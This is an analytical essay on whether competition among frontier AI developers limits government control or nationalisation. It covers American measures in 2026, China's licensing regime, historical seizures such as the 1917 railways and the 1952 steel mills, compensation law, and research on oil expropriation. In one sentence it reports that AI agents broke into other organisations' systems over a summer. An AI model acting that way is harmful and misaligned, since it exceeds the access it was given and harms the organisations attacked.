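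The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Each company therefore has a reason to do less than it promised, because a thorough audit costs money and may delay a product, while a superficial one looks much the same to customers. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to race, racing remained the better choice unless the penalty for it was large enough. Embarrassment may be too small a penalty, though companies that have just gone public, or hope to, may fear it more than others.

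The number of developers probably affected this measure more than it affected the June order. A company that made the promise alone would have been at a disadvantage, so it made sense to ask all the leading American developers to sign together. But Baker Botts notes that the accord does not seem to apply to the wider industry. Open-weight developers that did not sign, and all the Chinese developers, have promised nothing.

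On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy on AI. It will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. It can recommend measures but does not itself bind any developer. It will also consider how existing liability law applies when an AI system causes harm. If officials conclude that the law applies broadly, every developer would face the same legal risk without Congress passing a new law.

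Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The investigation would then be one of the few compulsory measures of 2026 to reach several developers at once. Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He therefore sees competition as a reason to enforce existing laws rather than write new ones.

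Congress may take a different view. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, although Democrats disagree about whether to create a special committee to do it. Trump could veto any bill they pass. States may act sooner, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

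### Shares and a draft bill

Proposals for public shareholdings would also apply to the leading companies together. Altman reportedly suggested that the government hold 5% of each company, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, 5% would have been worth about $48 billion and 50% about $483 billion. The smaller stake would have been worth more than five times what the government agreed to pay for its share of Intel.

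Altman's version makes more sense in an industry with several developers. If OpenAI alone gave away a 5% stake, its investors would own less while Anthropic's kept their full share. If all the companies give up the same percentage, none is at a disadvantage, and each may gain some political protection. So competition gives a company that expects to give up a stake a reason to want its rivals to do the same.

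A shareholder with 5% can vote but can rarely decide anything alone. With the 50% stake that Sanders proposes, the government could block most decisions if the shares carried votes, and would need little help to choose the board. The whole industry would then be close to state ownership, though the companies would remain separate. A government that owned half of each of five competitors might not want any of them to take customers from the others.

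As of early December, no frontier developer is publicly known to have given the government shares. Trump raised the possibility in June, but none of the measures that followed included a government stake. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November probably makes giving the government shares harder, because thousands of outside shareholders could object.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill goes further in principle, since it mentions "potential nationalization". The wording concerns superintelligence, whichever company builds it, so it would apply whether one developer reached that level alone or five reached it together. But the draft has no legal force, and mentioning nationalisation does not give officials the power to carry it out.

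The American measures and proposals compare as follows:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Voluntary for developers? | Did the number of developers shape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies | Yes | Little sign of it; rivalry with China did |
| Fable 5 directive | Anthropic | No | Rivals probably made it less costly to impose |
| GPT-5.6 request | Nobody | Formally | No; the model's ability prompted it |
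| September accord | Six companies, by promise | Yes | Probably, since all six signed together |
| FTC investigation | Several AI companies | No | No sign of it |
| Altman's 5% | Nobody yet | He presents it as a gift | Yes; it spares any one company a disadvantage |
| Sanders's 50% | Nobody yet | No, if Congress made it law | No sign of it |
| Blackburn's draft | Nobody yet | No, if a later law used the power | No; it concerns superintelligence |

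### How China directs many competing developers

Fierce competition between AI developers can coexist with close state control, as it does in China. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% in a price war that also involved ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek. Yet a company needs the state's consent to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for AI services that could influence public opinion, and make providers responsible for keeping out forbidden political content.

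By the end of 2024, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 generative AI services. A state can therefore run a licensing system that covers hundreds of companies. Each new developer adds some work for the regulator but does not make it easier for the others to avoid registering.

The Chinese state can also influence developers through what they buy and sell. It has discouraged large technology companies from buying some Nvidia chips, to create demand for Chinese ones, and some local governments subsidise computing time. Government offices and state-owned companies are important customers, so a developer that follows official priorities can expect more business. Several developers competing for the same chips and contracts may be easier to direct than one company the state cannot do without.

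The Communist Party provides a less formal channel. Chinese law requires companies to support the activities of party organisations within them. Senior officials also meet the heads of private companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. At such a meeting, an executive can learn what the government wants without receiving an order.

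Having a close rival does not protect a Chinese company that displeases the state. The financial company Ant Group ran the payment service Alipay, which competed with Tencent's WeChat Pay. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin. Ant remained privately owned, but regulators made it reorganise its business under closer supervision.

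This is good evidence against the strong claim that competition prevents state control, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in the United States, where the law is very different. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. If a Chinese developer were punished for refusing a military contract, it could not expect a judge to block the punishment, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic. It also could not expect hundreds of its rivals' employees to campaign for it in public.

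These differences change how much it costs to control many companies. In the earlier invented example, a rule worth 60 to the government cost 3 for each company it covered, so it was worth having until there were 20 companies. If lawsuits and lobbying raised the cost to 12 per company, the rule would stop being worthwhile at five. The increase might be smaller in practice, because one court decision can settle a law's validity for everyone. But an American government has more reason than a Chinese one to care how many companies it tries to control.

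China directs its developers closely but does not control everything they do. The state has let DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone in the world can download. It seems to care more about what chatbots tell people in China, and about reducing dependence on American chips, than about keeping these models from foreigners. That could change if a Chinese developer built a model with abilities like those of Mythos. Having rivals would then do little to protect that developer, since the regulator already has a way to reach all of them.

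### Shallow control or fast control

Competition may have limited the American government's control over AI developers in 2026. Officials considered mandatory approval but chose a voluntary review, which they shortened from 90 days to 30. They also allowed Fable back on the market in less than three weeks and accepted an accord without penalties. Companies that fear losing customers to rivals have a strong reason to resist long delays, and the government has a reason to take their objections seriously if it wants to stay ahead of China.

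A comparison with 2023 seems to support this reading, though the change of president may also explain the difference. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, and the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their test results. In 2026 the two leading developers were level, and the government mostly relied on voluntary measures. But Trump had come to office opposed to AI regulation, and might have preferred a voluntary system even if only one American company had been able to build a frontier model.

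Alternatively, competition may have made no difference to how fast government control grew. The timing of the measures mostly follows what the models did. Anthropic revealed Mythos's abilities in April, the testing agreements followed in May, and the order in June. The government intervened over GPT-5.6 because that model was about as capable as Mythos. The accord came after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. A single developer with the same models and the same accidents might have prompted the same response on nearly the same dates.

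Competition may even have made government control grow faster. Rivals reached Mythos's level within months, so the government soon had a second release to manage, and this time it acted before the launch instead of after. Researchers at another company found the weakness that led to the Fable directive. With a single developer, there would have been fewer launches and fewer outside experts to raise the alarm, although officials might have feared that developer more.

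The evidence for the second reading is somewhat better, because sources close to the decisions said the government acted because of the models' abilities, and nobody has reported that an official held back because there were several American developers. The two readings are partly compatible, since a government can step in more often while asking for less each time. A stricter test may come in 2027. If Congress or the president made government approval compulsory while the leading developers were still as close as they were in 2026, it would be hard to argue that competition keeps government control limited. If one developer pulled far ahead and the government then demanded much more from it than it had from OpenAI or Anthropic, that would be the best evidence so far that competition between close rivals had been restraining the government.

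## Takeovers in other industries

The American government seized no AI developer in 2026, but one year in one industry is a small sample. Governments were taking over companies long before AI existed. If competition protects companies, governments should have taken over industries with many firms less often than those with one or two. At first sight, seven well-known American and British cases give this idea little support.

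| Case | Number of firms | Trigger | What the state took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917–20 | Hundreds | Wartime congestion | Operation of the network; owners kept title and a guaranteed income | Congress returned them in March 1920 |
| US telephones, 1918–19 | AT&T and thousands of small independents | War, and a threatened telegraph strike | Operation of the lines | Returned after a year |
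| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | One of several national retailers | Defiance of a wartime labour order | Its Chicago premises, later sites in seven cities | Returned in October 1945 |
| US atomic energy, 1946 | No private developers | Secrecy and fear of the bomb's spread | Ownership of nuclear material and the plants that made it | Private reactors allowed under licence from 1954 |
| British coal, 1947 | About 800 | Low investment and a Labour election victory | Full ownership, with compensation | Privatised in 1994 |
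| US steel, 1952 | Dozens | An imminent national strike | Operation of most mills | Supreme Court struck it down after 55 days |
| Intel, 2025 | The only American-owned maker of the most advanced processors | A wish to keep chipmaking in the country | About 10% of the shares | Still held |

The American list could be much longer. Thomas Hanna's history of nationalisation in the United States, which Bunk excerpts, includes hundreds of companies taken over during and after the Second World War alone. Hanna, who argued in Jacobin that nationalisation deserves to lose its stigma, counts temporary control as well as lasting ownership. In many of his wartime cases, the government seized the companies and later returned them to their owners.

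A list of takeovers can't show how much competition reduces the risk of takeover, because most industries have many firms. Suppose a country has 90 industries with many firms and 10 with only one, and the state takes over five of the first group and two of the second. Five of the seven takeovers involve industries with many firms, yet the risk is under 6% for those industries and 20% for industries with one firm. Nobody has a reliable count of the industries that governments considered taking over but left alone, so the details of each case are more useful than the totals.

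### Many firms that stop together

In 1917 the American railways were carrying troops, weapons and food to the Atlantic ports. The companies competed for this traffic, and none wanted to hold back its own freight to make room for a rival's, so loaded wagons piled up in eastern yards while shippers elsewhere could not get any. The companies set up a board to run their lines as one network, but federal law forbade them to pool their freight and earnings. In December the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them, advised Congress to lift such restrictions or let the president run the railways. President Woodrow Wilson took control later that month.

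Competition did not protect the railways from takeover, because it was part of what the government wanted to fix. State operation cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. When Congress returned the railways to their owners, it also asked the commission to plan how to merge them into a small number of systems. AI developers that want to slow down together are in a similar position to the railways. Antitrust law discourages them from coordinating, so the government can either relax the law or do the coordinating itself.

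British coal had even more firms relative to its size. In 1945, a committee of mining engineers led by Charles Reid reported that many companies were too small, and the coalfields too awkwardly divided between them, to mechanise properly. The committee called for an authority with the power to force mergers but took no position on who should own the mines. The Labour Party had promised public ownership and won the election that July. Having 800 owners complicated the purchase, but this fragmentation was also one of the best arguments for public ownership.

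The steel companies had no such problem in 1952. They competed, they were mostly profitable, and the government could buy from any of them. But the United Steelworkers union had called a national strike for 9 April, so the government was about to lose nearly all its suppliers at once. In the earlier formula, the value of the best willing rival, q2, would have dropped to almost nothing however many steel companies there were. A single event, such as a shared security flaw, a failure at a cloud company or a joint refusal to do certain work, could similarly stop several AI developers at once.

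### Defying an order

The government's takeover of Montgomery Ward is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that competition protects a company. Montgomery Ward sold clothes, furniture and farm equipment in shops and by mail, and it had a larger rival in Sears, Roebuck. The government could easily have done without its goods.

Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, refused to extend a union contract as the National War Labor Board had ordered. In April 1944 the government took over the company's Chicago premises, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. Officials left after two weeks, but the dispute continued. In December the army took over sites in seven cities and kept them until after the war.

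The retailer's defiance mattered to President Franklin Roosevelt because unions had promised not to strike during the war, and in return the board settled their disputes with employers. If one large employer could ignore the board, the unions might go back to striking in more important industries. In September 1918, the government also took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson after it rejected a ruling by an earlier labour board, even though its competitor Colt also made revolvers.

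In both cases the government was defending its authority, much as Pete Hegseth did when Anthropic refused his terms. Buying from a rival supplier does little to defend that authority. But these seizures were relatively easy because the government was fighting a world war, the managers and workers it needed mostly stayed, and it could return the business with little harm. Excluding Ward from federal contracts would also have been a weak punishment, because the company depended on ordinary shoppers.

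### Few firms, or none

The telephone industry was close to a monopoly, since AT&T carried most calls and the thousands of independents were mainly small local companies. In July 1918, when telegraph workers were threatening to strike, Congress gave President Wilson the power to take over the telephone and telegraph systems. His postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had wanted public ownership for years, and he took the telephones as well as the telegraphs. AT&T negotiated terms that protected its dividends, and Burleson raised long-distance charges. The company came out of state control with higher rates and its dominance intact. A firm with few rivals was therefore exposed to a takeover, but it could also bargain for favorable terms.

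The US atomic energy monopoly, often cited as a model for a centralised AI project, had no competing developers to replace, since the army had paid for the atomic bomb from the start. In 1946 Congress decided to keep what the government had already built and to prevent private ownership of nuclear material. Companies still did much of the work under contract. General Electric, for instance, ran the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington state.

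Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, partly because it wanted civilian power stations and feared that the Soviet Union and Britain would build them first. Companies could then own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel for another ten years. Rivalry with other countries therefore helped to end state ownership in this case, but secrecy and licensing remained.

Intel has strong competitors in Taiwan and South Korea, but no other American-owned company manufactures processors as advanced as Intel's. In August 2025 President Trump called for its chief executive to resign over his business ties to China. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for grants, most of which Congress had already funded to support chipmaking. The government got the shares for less than the market price. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote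 with the board on most matters.

The deal has encouraged more like it. Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, wrote in June 2026 that Intel's value had quintupled, which made the government's stake worth about $50 billion. Trump told Fortune that he "should have asked for more". By June the government had also bought stakes in several rare-earth companies and, in May, several quantum computing companies, including IBM. Competition among the quantum companies didn't stop the government from buying shares in them.

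Dolan also cites Nicholas Mulder, a professor at Cornell, who counts half a trillion dollars of assets that governments worldwide have taken since 2020, the first such surge since the 1970s. A small shareholding is the mildest form of this increasingly common practice.

### Industries that governments left alone

The arms industry had several features that might have led to a takeover. It made weapons and depended on the state, and after the First World War many Americans believed it had helped drag the country into the fighting. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated the industry from 1934 to 1936, and a majority recommended public ownership of much of it, but Congress did not act. In Britain, a royal commission considered a state monopoly on arms manufacture and rejected it in 1936.

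Since then the American government has bought weapons mainly from private companies, though it still owns some ammunition plants that contractors run. Mergers reduced the number of large aerospace and defence contractors from 51 in the 1990s to five by the early 2020s. The government took over none of the five, although the loss of rivals should have raised the risk of takeover if competition had been protecting them.

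A better explanation is that these companies do what the Pentagon wants. It is their main customer and decides what they build, and they need government permission to sell abroad. This gives the government access without a seizure, and the export rules address much of its motive to deny access to others. Smith & Wesson, which refused a government order, was at greater risk of takeover than Lockheed Martin is today, despite having more competitors.

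Encryption is a closer comparison with AI because it is software that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared they would be unable to monitor criminals. Officials therefore had an access motive and a denial motive.

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and tried to keep access to encrypted telephone calls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991. After it spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government unlock them. Few customers wanted it, and the researcher Matt Blaze found a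 way to defeat the unlocking feature. In 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions.

The US government never took over an encryption company in the 1990s, but its export rules bound every American exporter of encryption for most of the decade. Competition helped to defeat the rules, because American software makers could point to foreign companies that were already selling strong encryption. Free copies on the internet probably mattered at least as much, and courts had begun to treat computer code as protected speech. The use of rules fits the earlier invented example, in which the presence of many companies leads a government to choose a rule over takeovers. The rules' eventual failure fits the part of that example about freely available copies. The comparison with AI is limited because nobody thought an encryption company might become powerful enough to challenge the state.

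### What a president can seize

When President Harry Truman took over the steel mills during the Korean War, he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, and on the danger of a steel shortage. He did not claim that a law allowed the takeover. His order was fairly gentle, since the companies' own presidents kept running the mills for the government and shareholders could still receive dividends.

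In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take property, and that Truman had neither. Preventing strikes from stopping production, he wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Congress had refused in 1947 to give presidents the power to take property for this purpose.

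Six justices ruled against Truman and three for him, but the six disagreed about how far a president may go in an emergency. Only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become the most influential. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

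The ruling therefore limits a president acting alone much more than it limits the state. Black called Congress's power to authorise the taking of private property "beyond question". A frightened Congress could quickly pass a law authorising the takeover of an AI developer, and the Court's reasoning would then protect the developer much less. Nothing in Black's opinion suggests that the number of steel companies mattered.

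In 1952, two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, which Truman's government admitted it had not met. One, a part of the Defense Production Act, has since lapsed. The other, a part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets a president take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for certain military supplies. A data centre might count as a plant, but no court has decided whether a trained model counts as a supply.

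Courts can also take time to act. A district judge ruled against the steel seizure after 22 days, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court's decision on 2 June. It had held them for 55 days, slightly longer than a new leader typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. A president could lose a case just as quickly today and still have controlled the best model for as long as it led.

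### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the property's market value. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, taking the whole company would cost about as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. If OpenAI cost the same, the two together would cost nearly $2 trillion. Taking Google and Meta as well would cost far more.

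Other kinds of takeover would be cheaper. The table uses Anthropic's May valuation and, for temporary use, an assumed fair payment of 8% of the company's value per year. A court might choose a very different rate.

| What the government takes | Approximate payment |
|---|---|
| The whole company | $965 billion |
| 51% of the shares | $492 billion |
| Control for six months | $39 billion, plus any losses it causes |

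Compensation for a takeover could be large. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that an Omaha laundry could claim for the value of its customer routes after the army took over its plant during the Second World War. An AI developer that lost its business customers during a seizure could make a similar claim. But some wartime awards were very small. The Pewee coal company, whose mine the government seized in 1943 to stop a strike, was entitled to $2,241.26.

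The net cost would also be lower than the payment, because the government would own something valuable afterwards. If a takeover destroyed a fifth of Anthropic's value, as in the earlier example, the government would pay $965 billion for a company worth $772 billion. The $193 billion difference would be wasted, apart from any legal expenses and political damage. The full $965 billion would still matter to Congress if it had to borrow the money.

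Competition can reduce this bill. In an earlier example, a monopoly earned $200 billion a year, while five rivals earned $80 billion between them. If investors valued each company at 20 times its annual profit, the monopoly would cost $4 trillion to buy, while the five rivals would cost $320 billion each, or $1.6 trillion together. Although rivals reduce the government's need for any one developer, they also make that developer cheaper to take over.

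The duty to pay would not necessarily stop a seizure at the time, because owners often have to sue for the money afterwards. Truman's lawyers argued that the courts did not need to intervene immediately because the steel companies could sue later. The Supreme Court disagreed because it doubted that the companies could recover money for an unlawful seizure, and thought much of the damage to a working business would be difficult or impossible to measure. The damage would be even harder to measure for an AI developer that depends on its researchers' goodwill.

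The government usually owes no compensation for milder controls. Courts rarely treat a regulation as a taking unless it removes nearly all of a property's value or allows a physical intrusion. The Commerce Department could switch off access to Fable 5 for 18 days without offering to buy Anthropic. The government also avoids owing compensation when a company accepts a government shareholding under pressure, as with Intel's discounted shares. At current valuations, the duty to pay gives officials a strong reason to prefer soft nationalisation, whether the industry has one developer or five.

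### Why states expropriate

Most research on takeovers concerns foreign companies in developing countries. Its best-known idea is the "obsolescing bargain", which the economist Raymond Vernon set out in 1971. Before a mining company invests, it can choose another country, so the host government offers it low taxes and a long lease. Once the company has spent heavily on the mine, it cannot move it. The government also learns more about the business. The original terms begin to look too generous to officials, who demand higher taxes, a share of the company or the whole mine.

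This model described many of the takeovers of mines and oil fields in the 1970s. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) recount that tests in manufacturing and in richer countries gave much weaker results, and that most scholars of international business had come to think the model was no longer useful. Many case studies suggested that multinational companies kept enough bargaining power to prevent governments from exploiting them.

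*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) is the main test in manufacturing. Kobrin used data on 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries to study what affected the share of each subsidiary that its parent company owned. Ownership cannot exceed 100%, so he used a statistical method that allows for differences among wholly owned subsidiaries that this limit may hide. About a third of the observations came from Brazil and Mexico, but allowing for those two countries changed the results little.

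Kobrin found that bargaining power helped explain the outcomes, but that manufacturers, unlike mining companies, did not automatically lose it over time. Power tended to shift to governments when the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to a global business. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, companies lost power very slowly and could even gain it. A government that took over such a factory would soon have needed newer technology from the company it had expelled.

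His explanation rests on technology and global integration, not the number of competitors. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, did find that competition appeared to affect how much of a subsidiary a foreign company owned, along with the company's technology, the variety of its products and how much it exported within its own group. They cautioned that some of these relationships were not simple. Bargaining theory suggests that rivals should weaken a company's position in these negotiations, since a government that can invite any of five carmakers can insist that each accept a local partner. But these negotiations concern ownership at the start, and a company can lose them without ever facing seizure.

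Governments have taken over foreign companies most conspicuously in the oil industry. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011). Their model has one government and one foreign-owned company. The government would usually do better to leave production to an efficient company and tax it, but no outside authority can make the government keep its promises. The government therefore leaves the company alone only while future cooperation is worth more to it than what it could take now.

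Suppose the government will earn 10 more over the coming years if a private company runs the field than if the government does. In an ordinary year, the company's share of the profits is 5, so the government would lose more than it gained by seizing the field. In a year of very high prices, the company's share is 15, so the government would come out ahead by seizing the field, even though doing so is wasteful.

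The evidence fits this reasoning. An earlier version of the study, summarised on VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Takeovers were more likely when oil prices were above their long-term trend, and in countries whose political institutions placed few limits on the leader. The second pattern also held within individual countries over time. Takeovers nearly disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s, when prices were low, and returned when prices rose.

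*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) reached similar conclusions using data from 65 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. It counted the creation of a national oil company as a nationalisation. Governments were also more likely to nationalise after others had done so, probably because they had less reason to fear retaliation. If that applies to AI, a takeover of developers in China or the United States could make takeovers elsewhere more likely.

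Mahdavi adds that leaders may nationalise when they think profits are shared unfairly. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, after Britain had for years received more of the profits than Iran. Saudi Arabia and the United States had nearly equal shares, and the Saudi takeover did not begin until 1974. In each country a single foreign-owned company produced almost all the oil, so the number of producers cannot explain the 23-year difference.

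Neither oil study tested whether the number of companies affected the risk of takeover, so they don't show that competition is unimportant. But prices and political institutions predicted takeovers well enough without counting companies. This research suggests that how well courts and legislatures restrain the government deserves at least as much attention as the gap between the leading models when judging the risk to AI developers. Foreign ownership in these studies makes the comparison with AI less clear, because American developers belong mostly to Americans, who can vote and lobby, and the US government cannot win popularity by driving out foreigners.

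### Staff, data centres and copies

When the US government seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, the mills could still make steel, and their workers had few other mills to join. If a government took over one AI developer, the developer's researchers could leave for its rivals, so the government might end up with a much less capable company than the one it seized.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of asset protects companies. *The Operational Hedging Properties of Intangible Assets* (Doukas and Padmanabhan, 2002) studied American companies that had to give up operations abroad between 1965 and 1988, and found that intangible assets gave them some protection against nationalisation. But a multinational could usually keep its research staff in its home country, out of reach of the government that took its factory, whereas most of an American AI developer's researchers live under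 the government that might take it over.

Data centres are more like mines. A developer cannot move one after spending tens of billions of dollars on it, and a government could seize it without persuading any researcher to stay. Unlike a mine, a data centre loses much of its value within a few years as better chips appear. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep buying new chips, and would still need people or AI systems able to use them. Many developers also rent their computing power, so officials might get it more easily by pressuring a cloud company.

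If the oil model applies to AI developers, a takeover would be most tempting when the government could gain a lot immediately and would lose little in later improvements. A breakthrough would increase the immediate gain, as a rise in the oil price does. But seizing the company would put later improvements at risk, and these are worth a great deal while models improve every few months. If progress slowed, or AI systems did most of the research, the government would lose less by ending its cooperation with the company. The bargain might then become obsolete after all, even if several close rivals remained.

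The biggest weakness of the historical comparison is that AI models can be copied. When the steel companies won in court, they got their mills back. A court could also return an AI developer's offices and data centres and order officials to delete any models they had copied, but it would be much harder to check that they had deleted every copy. A government that wanted only the current model might therefore get it through a short, illegal seizure, and might not need to take over the company at all.
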